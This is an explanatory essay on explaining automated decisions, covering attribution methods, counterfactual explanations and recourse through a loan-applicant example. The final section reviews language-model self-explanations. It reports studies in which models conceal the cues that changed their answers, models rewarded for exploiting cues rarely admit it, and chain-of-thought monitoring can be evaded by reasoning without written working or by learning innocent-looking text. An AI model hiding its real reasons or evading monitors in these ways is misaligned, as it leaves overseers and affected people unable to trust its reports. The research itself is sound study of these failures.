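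The theorem limits how reliably anyone can use the score to tell whether a model is rising or falling near a given person. The worst-case success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin already achieves. The two main conditions are that the baseline includes cases outside the range the question is about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend as model B does. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear formulas aren't, and most attribution methods describe a linear formula correctly.

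This is a worst-case result, so real models might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

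Shapley values compare a case with a baseline, so they were never meant to answer these questions, but people use them this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That doesn't follow, because in one row of Ana's table her debt scores zero even though it made the difference between refusal and approval.

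Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it many times. They proved that this works if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example of a watermark covering 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect the model's sensitivity to it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and many inputs, but very little for a lender that wants to know how a different debt would have changed the result.

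*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, and a computer has checked the proof. When two inputs are closely correlated, such as salary and monthly bank deposits, two equally accurate models could rely on different ones, as with the predictive multiplicity described earlier. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a ranking that is faithful to each model must reverse. The ranking can stay the same only if it is wrong about one model or leaves the two inputs unranked.

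### Evaluations on language models

Language models take in long texts, and a useful attribution would identify the words or sentences that led to an answer. Researchers have recently found it hard even to measure whether an attribution does this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers use "faithfulness" for tests that are not equivalent. One common test removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the output changes. Another checks whether the scores add up to the output. SHAP scores always do by construction, as in every row of Ana's table.

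Removal tests can also be unreliable. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that several methods had picked out and found that this changed the output only to a limited extent, because a model can write plausible text from memory. A small change might therefore mean that the method picked the wrong sentence, or that the model could produce similar output without the right one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that an existing test could be unfair to some methods merely because their scores had a different average.

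*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the two main families of methods, those that use gradients and those that delete parts of the input, both have a basic flaw. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, but people want to know what would happen without a whole word or passage. Deleting the passage can show this only if the model handles the remaining text normally, and that text is unlike its training data, so the response may only reflect the text's oddness. The paper proposes training models on texts with parts hidden, so that hiding a part later is a fair test of its effect.

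*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the text a model has already written as well as through the prompt. On two 8-billion-parameter models, its method beat the standard approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. However, the standard approach was a weak starting point, and the comparisons used the kind of removal test that others have questioned.

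*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 patterns of activity inside a language model. The researchers changed each pattern and compared the effect with SHAP's score. SHAP had some success at identifying which patterns mattered, with a correlation of about 0.26. For whether a pattern pushed the output up or down, SHAP's correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the weights of a simple linear model had a correlation of 0.41. An applicant who is told that an input "counted against you" relies on that direction being correct.

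### Debugging, auditing and the AI Act

The best defence of attributions is that they are useful for debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more. Using attributions alongside other checks is sensible, because a developer who sees "Posting" at the top of a list can delete the word, retrain and find out whether it mattered, so a misleading attribution wastes only some time. Training for agreement is less convincing, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Fresz and colleagues think that using several methods can help to spot errors, but note that there is no established way to resolve conflicts between them.

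The defence assumes that whoever runs the method wants to find faults. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a deliberately racist model can receive innocent-looking attributions from both methods while still discriminating. A regulator therefore can't clear a lender on attributions alone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They add that checking outcomes isn't enough either, since a model could approve two applicants who differ only in their protected group, yet penalise one more heavily for debt.

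Companies that are legally required to explain a decision still have to choose a method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked ten methods against the EU AI Act's provisions in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and including only inputs that matter, then weighted the ratings by how strongly each provision seems to require the property. For Article 86, which covers explanations to affected people, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. LIME was rated 1 for stability and no higher than 3 on any property.

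The ranking is a useful checklist, but its numbers look more exact than they are. ChatGPT drafted the ratings from the literature and the researchers then revised them all, so the ratings are expert opinions rather than measurements. The researchers gave SHAP the maximum of 5 for leaving out irrelevant inputs and for catching every relevant one, which is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, or with a baseline that gives Ana's debt a score of zero. The leading methods stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful. They state that a high score does not prove compliance. Fresz and colleagues examined data protection, company and product liability law, and concluded that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of the three, mainly because they can't guarantee that an explanation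 is correct.

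## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the inputs would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed 2,000 less". *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) traces the method to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made the method popular for explaining decisions about people.

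### How the search works

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. The counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one applicant's data instead. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program keeps increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Wachter and colleagues started from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

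The distance measure determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance of people's values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

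They showed how much this matters with a small neural network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam score, an earlier grade average and race. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With squared, unscaled differences, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, and another's to −1.6. With the suggested measure, it changed only the exam score for the three white students. For the two black students it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Race may also have affected the white students' predictions, even though their explanations didn't mention it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

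The lender doesn't have to disclose the model, as with the reruns that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed. Ana can use "a debt of 10" without knowing whether the lender has a formula or a neural network. The CJEU suggested that such an answer might satisfy the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to go further than the law requires and give counterfactuals on request for any automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a person took part.

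The method works less well for images. The same kind of search can find a change that is too small for a person to see but makes a network classify the image as a completely different object. That change may be the nearest counterfactual, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### Ana's three counterfactuals

Ana scored 38 and needed 50. Changing any one of her inputs would have been enough. The last column repeats her Shapley values, which compare her with an applicant who has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and no missed payments.

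| Change to Ana's record | New score | Attribution score of that input |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 42 | 50 | −10 |
| Debt from 12 to 10 | 50 | −9 |
| No missed payment | 58 | −15 |

Measured in money, the smallest change is to debt, which has the lowest attribution score. Both accounts are correct because, as *Monetizing Explainable AI* puts it, counterfactuals explain a decision and attributions explain a predicted score. The attributions divide the 34-point gap between Ana and one other applicant, while the counterfactual shows only what would get her to 50. Paying off 2 thousand of debt is enough because it removes the whole extra penalty.

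The counterfactual about debt is more useful to Ana if she wants a loan, but the attributions are more useful if a clerk recorded her payment wrongly, because they put the missed payment first. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) draws a similar contrast between counterfactuals and the reasons that US lenders must give. Those reasons can point to an applicant's worst deficiencies. Counterfactuals point to criteria the applicant nearly met, so someone who is given only a counterfactual may never learn what counted most against them.

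Attributions can also highlight inputs that a person can't use to change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a person who was denied credit by a model. None of the four inputs with the highest SHAP scores could have helped, because the person either couldn't change them, as with age, or wouldn't have been approved after changing them. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have helped, but neither was among those four inputs.

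Their alternative is to score each input by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Suppose Ana could pay off any whole number of thousands of her debt, or raise her income by up to 10 thousand. Of the 12 possible reductions in debt, 11 would get her the loan, so debt scores 11/12. Income scores zero because she would need to raise it by 12 thousand, and the missed payment scores zero because she can't undo it. This order is almost the reverse of the attribution ranking.

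Some people score zero on everything because no change they could make would help. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold the explanation from them and notify its developers or a regulator. Notifying a regulator is sensible, but withholding the explanation seems wrong, because people who will be refused whatever they do have an especially good reason to object.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

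Since several counterfactuals can be true at once, someone has to decide which ones the applicant sees. The distance measure makes this choice look objective, but the answer can depend on who else applied. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's applicants is 8 for income and 4 for debt. Ana's change in income has a distance of 12/8 = 1.5 and her change in debt has a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, so the lender tells her about debt. At a second lender with the same formula but different customers, the figures are 15 and 2. The distances are now 0.8 and 1, so that lender tells her to earn 12 thousand more. (The measure can't handle the missed payment at all without an adjustment. If most applicants have never missed one, its median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero.)

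People don't always want the nearest counterfactual either. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that workers' preferred counterfactual matched the nearest one in only 63.81% of cases. After a second study, in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications over two days, the researchers built a model of how users choose, which predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. To use the model, a lender would need to know something about how hard each change would be for the applicant.

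The choice also gives the lender power. Barocas and colleagues point out that credit decisions are rarely just yes or no, because lenders also set an interest rate. A lender could tell Ana how to qualify for a more profitable, high-interest loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheaper one.

### From a changed input to an action

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision, but not how the applicant can achieve it. In Wachter and colleagues' own medical example, a woman learns that she would have had a diabetes risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, but she can't simply choose her insulin level.

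Actions also tend to change several inputs at once. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who hears only that he needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment and gets him refused again. If he instead waited for a raise in his current job, he might need a smaller increase than the lender said, because his length of employment would also grow.

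Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching for the cheapest action rather than the nearest set of inputs. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But suppose that a person's balance depends partly on salary, at 30 cents for each dollar. The method works out the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

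1. Use the record to find what is particular to this person. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, the applicant has $2,500 more than salary alone would predict.
2. Make the change, which brings the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so the raise is enough by itself. By the researchers' measure, which divides each change by the range of that input, the raise is about half as large a change as saving $5,000. Many people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise, so this method also depends heavily on how someone measures the size of a change.

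They also tried the causal method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The causal method's recommendation was to wait a year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models had turned down, the actions recommended by the nearest-counterfactual approach took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. Those figures assume that the causal relationships are right, and the researchers had estimated them by fitting straight lines to the data.

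Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and to explain to laypeople. They argued that a person who only wants to check the data for mistakes doesn't need one. That is reasonable, but an applicant who spends a year following the lender's advice needs that advice to be right about causes.

### What the lender doesn't know

Even a good causal model leaves out most of an applicant's life. Someone who needs better health insurance won't stay in a job just to improve a credit score, and a parent without childcare may be unable to take extra shifts. To give advice that respects people's plans, the lender would have to collect information about their health, families and ambitions, which would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. They suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's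 interest when they explain a decision, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on this problem. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The software that wrote the explanations had no data on when the college offered each course.

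In the first experiment, some letters gave a counterfactual and others gave reason codes, which are lists of the factors that mattered most. Students were accepted about equally often either way. But when the recommended courses fitted badly with the timetable, counterfactuals led to later acceptances. Most participants who saw counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those who saw reason codes more often considered speed as well. Showing how much each factor contributed, alongside the reason codes, made no significant difference. Two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but the acceptances still came later when the courses fitted badly with the timetable.

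Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them. One possible improvement is to give a range instead of a single value, such as "any debt of 10 or less". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an online study with 236 participants, argues that users benefit from such ranges.

### When the model changes first

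An applicant may need months to act on an explanation, and the lender may retrain its model in that time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that existing methods generally assume that the model stays fixed and that the world changes only through the applicant's own actions. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites earlier work showing that a counterfactual for one model may fail on another, equally good model.

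The second formula from Ana's lender, S = 40 + I − D − 8M, shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender is using it when Dan applies with an income of 25, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. He scores 45, and the lender tells him he needs an income of 30. He finds better-paid work and reapplies, but by then the lender has switched to its original formula. Dan's application is now identical to Ana's, so his score falls to 38 even though he reached the income the lender told him he needed.

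If many applicants follow a lender's advice, the lender's data will shift, and the next model may treat the same inputs differently. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which anyone whose action would have satisfied the old model must also satisfy the model trained after people have acted.

Wachter and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, in which the lender promises to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a fixed period. This moves the risk of a new model from the applicant to the lender, who is better placed to bear it. A lender would probably want a short period, so the promise would help Ana more than someone who has to change careers.

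Barocas and colleagues add that further increases in a favourable factor may not always help. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who stays too long could end up worse off. Ana's lender has no such reversals, but it would still refuse her if she paid off only 1 thousand.

### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

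All of this concerns recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision and tries again. Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals also help people contest a decision, and consider three kinds of error.

Counterfactuals are most useful for revealing discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is the smaller change. Revealing discrimination usually means considering changes to things people can't alter. Recourse methods leave those changes out, so a single explanation can't be expected to both reveal discrimination and show people what they could change to get a different decision.

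Some cases need evidence beyond the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would then have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. His previous job reports could help with that, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

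Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that an employer shouldn't use, there are 1,023 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which combinations to disclose can leave out the incriminating ones, which Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

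A model can also be accurate in general but rely on a pattern that doesn't fit a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He could argue that he is one of the 5% of people a 95% accurate model gets wrong. The example is a little awkward because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction might be right for a different reason. But it supports their point that he would need a lot of medical knowledge to use the explanation.

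Counterfactuals are least efficient at finding faulty data or calculations. For example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her what ratio she needed, she can work out that hers is already low enough and that something is wrong. If it tells her about some other input, she won't discover the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

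Wachter and colleagues were more optimistic, because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone and a counterfactual identifies one that mattered. A lender could combine the two suggestions by showing Ana her whole file and marking each entry where an error would have changed the decision. A mistake in the calculation is harder to catch, because a faulty program repeats it on every run. To catch one, Aisha would have to see the ratio the bank calculated as well as the debt and income it used.

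### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. An applicant could use a limited number of queries to see what the model would have decided if certain inputs were different. Behm could have tested his suspicion about the personality test instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. Companies would find it harder to hide awkward answers, and applicants could base their queries on private circumstances without revealing them. Similar tools already exist for recourse, such as Credit Karma's simulator, which shows people how changes might affect their credit score.

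The number of queries has to be limited because the answers reveal information about the model and possibly about the people in its training data. For example, if a lender considers debts in whole thousands up to 100,000 and approves everyone below some cut-off, someone can find the cut-off with seven well-chosen queries. A lower limit gives more protection but makes applicants more likely to run out of queries before finding anything useful. Huang and Grote think the balance should depend on what is at stake.

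Applicants also have to know what to ask. They could start with their most plausible suspicion or spread their queries across different kinds of input. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a short document listing the inputs the model relies on most, and access to a caseworker who has seen other contested decisions. A caseworker who knew Behm's medical history might have suggested asking about the personality test even if Behm had not thought of it.

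This costs much more than an automatic sentence at the end of a refusal letter because it requires caseworkers. People who learn how a model works can also adjust their records to suit it, which is easier for those who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. But part of the cost comes from keeping the model secret. If Ana's lender published its three-input formula, she could test as many changes as she liked by hand.

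## Explanations a language model gives of itself

A large language model can write out reasons for its decision, whereas an applicant who queries a lender's formula has to infer the reasons from its outputs. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads her whole file, including a note from a branch employee who thinks she is a bad risk. The model rejects her application and writes a letter citing her missed payment and her debt of 12 thousand. The lender then edits the file and runs the model again.

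| File the model reads | Decision the letter implies | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's file, with the note | refuse | refuse |
| No missed payment and a debt of 8, with the note | approve | refuse |
| Ana's file, without the note | refuse | approve |

Every fact in the letter is correct, and both reasons are sensible for a lender, but the letter omits the note, which determined the decision.

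### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It passes the text so far through its layers, picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. If Ana asks for reasons after the refusal, the model produces them in the same way, by continuing a text that now contains her file, the decision and her question. It can draw on the many explanations of refused loans that people have written, which mention debts and missed payments. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the new text matches the calculation that produced the refusal. Models can misdescribe even how they do arithmetic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds that the training text also contains people's descriptions of their own thoughts, which a model can imitate whether or not it has access to its own workings. The shoppers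 who chose between identical stockings did something similar when they gave a plausible theory of their choice.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. Because the model produces its answer from text that includes the chain of thought, the chain can influence the answer, unlike reasons written after a decision. It may still have little influence, because the model can settle on an answer within its layers early on and then write reasoning that leads there. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found substantial variation between tasks in how much the answer depended on the text.

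### Planting a cue

One test of faithfulness plants something in the input that ought not to matter, as the employee's note did in Ana's file:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
4. Count how often its explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right option always came first. The models began to favour the first option, but their explanations gave other reasons.

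In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In another experiment, models rewarded in training for exploiting cues learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

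Young repeated the cue test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the cue. By its judgment, the models disclosed the cue 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The disclosure rate varied with the type of cue but hardly at all with the model's size.

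| What the cue told the model | Share of changed answers with the cue disclosed |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were blunter, the judge probably accepted more as disclosure, and the model may have been updated in between. The judging method also makes a large difference. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the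 professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A letter to Ana could likewise mention the employee's note in passing without identifying it as decisive.

The test can also make models look worse than they are. A model may switch answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, and the test would count that as a concealed influence. The cue about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers in almost 6,000 runs, so chance could account for a noticeable share of those changes.

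Young's most important result for applicants comes from comparing the chain of thought with the final answer. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, because a short final answer has to leave out most of the reasoning. But a refusal letter is a final answer, and an applicant who reads it is no better off if the cue was left out only for brevity.

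### Predicting the model's other answers

The cue test may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that it works only when the cues change a model's answers, which happens less often with newer models. They prefer counterfactual simulatability, which tests whether someone who reads an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions.

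*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

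An explanation's precision is the share of related questions on which a reader's inference from it matches the model's answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written afterwards. Precision also didn't correlate with how correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training models on human approval can make their explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

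A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the reader would have done with no explanation at all. Mayne and colleagues therefore had their readers predict each answer twice, without the explanation and then with it, and calculated

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A result of zero means they did not improve accuracy, and a negative result means they reduced it.

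The researchers asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, for yes-or-no judgements about people. Some questions were based on health records and moral dilemmas. Others were closer to Ana's situation, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, would leave their job or would respond to a bank's marketing. For most of the datasets, each related question described a real person in the same data who differed from the original person in at most two characteristics. Five smaller language models served as readers.

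For every model, explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the errors in predicting its answers, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They removed the largest share of errors on diabetes prediction (42.8%) and the smallest on moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But for one model, knowing its usual answer to every question would have removed 77.8% of the errors, compared with the 35.6% that its explanations removed.

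They also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different model family. If a model knows something special about itself, its own explanation should help more, and it did in all five families of models. The advantage was small:

| Model family | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
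| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but an outsider who had seen only the question and the answer could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers seem to learn mostly which factors would affect a sensible model's answer from these explanations.

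Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. Small models had the highest rates, and the leading models were mostly at 6% to 8%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. This appears to show a concealed preference, but the case wasn't typical. In the income data, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race, sex or age made no difference.

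The readers in this study were language models, and people might learn less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human readers as well, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

A model that could observe its own calculation would have a better basis for explaining it. Researchers call this ability introspection and have tested for it in two main ways.

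Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new kinds of task. The researchers also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, which suggests that Llama's predictions did not depend on the examples alone. The models still failed when a question concerned a long output, such as a story.

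A model might predict its own behaviour by internally computing its answer to the hypothetical question and reporting a property of that answer. This would predict what the model would do without identifying why. A lender can get the same information more reliably by running the model on the altered application.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the activity inside the model when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. This left a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text.

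Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have invented the rest of their descriptions, such as how a thought felt.

Later experiments have found similar abilities in models that outsiders can examine, though success rates vary widely. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected only 0.3% of injections. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. An ability that depends so heavily on the preceding text is a poor basis for a letter to an applicant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026)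 tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected the injection less than 32% of the time for just over half of them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently apples.

That last result suggests that models notice something odd without observing what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections too, even after the researchers had explained the difference, so they seem to have had a general sense that something was unusual. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, because people outside Anthropic can't access those models' internal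 activity.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on such self-knowledge as mixed. Noticing an artificial pattern is also very different from knowing which fact in a file led to a refusal. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Singh and colleagues, is closer to what Ana needs. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, then asked the models what the weights were, and the models reported them accurately. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it, but this would matter little to Ana if the weights were right. However, the researchers could check the answers because they had set the weights, and a lender using an ordinary language model has no known weights to check against.

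### Hard problems and written reasoning

There is a good argument for trusting a chain of thought when the problem is hard. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing the next word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, so a reader can see part of how the model reached its answer.

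*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, recommended monitoring models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supports the recommendation. It found that reading the chain of thought worked far better than looking at actions and final outputs alone, and that misbehaviour was easier to detect when models reasoned at greater length. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that asking the model follow-up questions helped further.

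It is easier for a chain of thought to help detect misbehaviour than to explain a decision. A safety team needs only one clue that something is wrong, so a chain of thought can leave out a lot and still be useful to them. To be useful to Ana, it has to include the particular reason that made the difference.

The argument also weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how AISI tested this with mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

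Training can also make a model's written reasoning differ from its actual calculation. If developers reward a chain of thought for looking harmless, the model can learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways this mismatch can arise. Developers may accidentally let the chain of thought influence the grade, or build models that reason in internal activity instead of words. Even if they grade only the final answer, the same network writes both the answer and the chain of thought, so habits learned for one can spread to the other. The paper's own experiments concern rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted.

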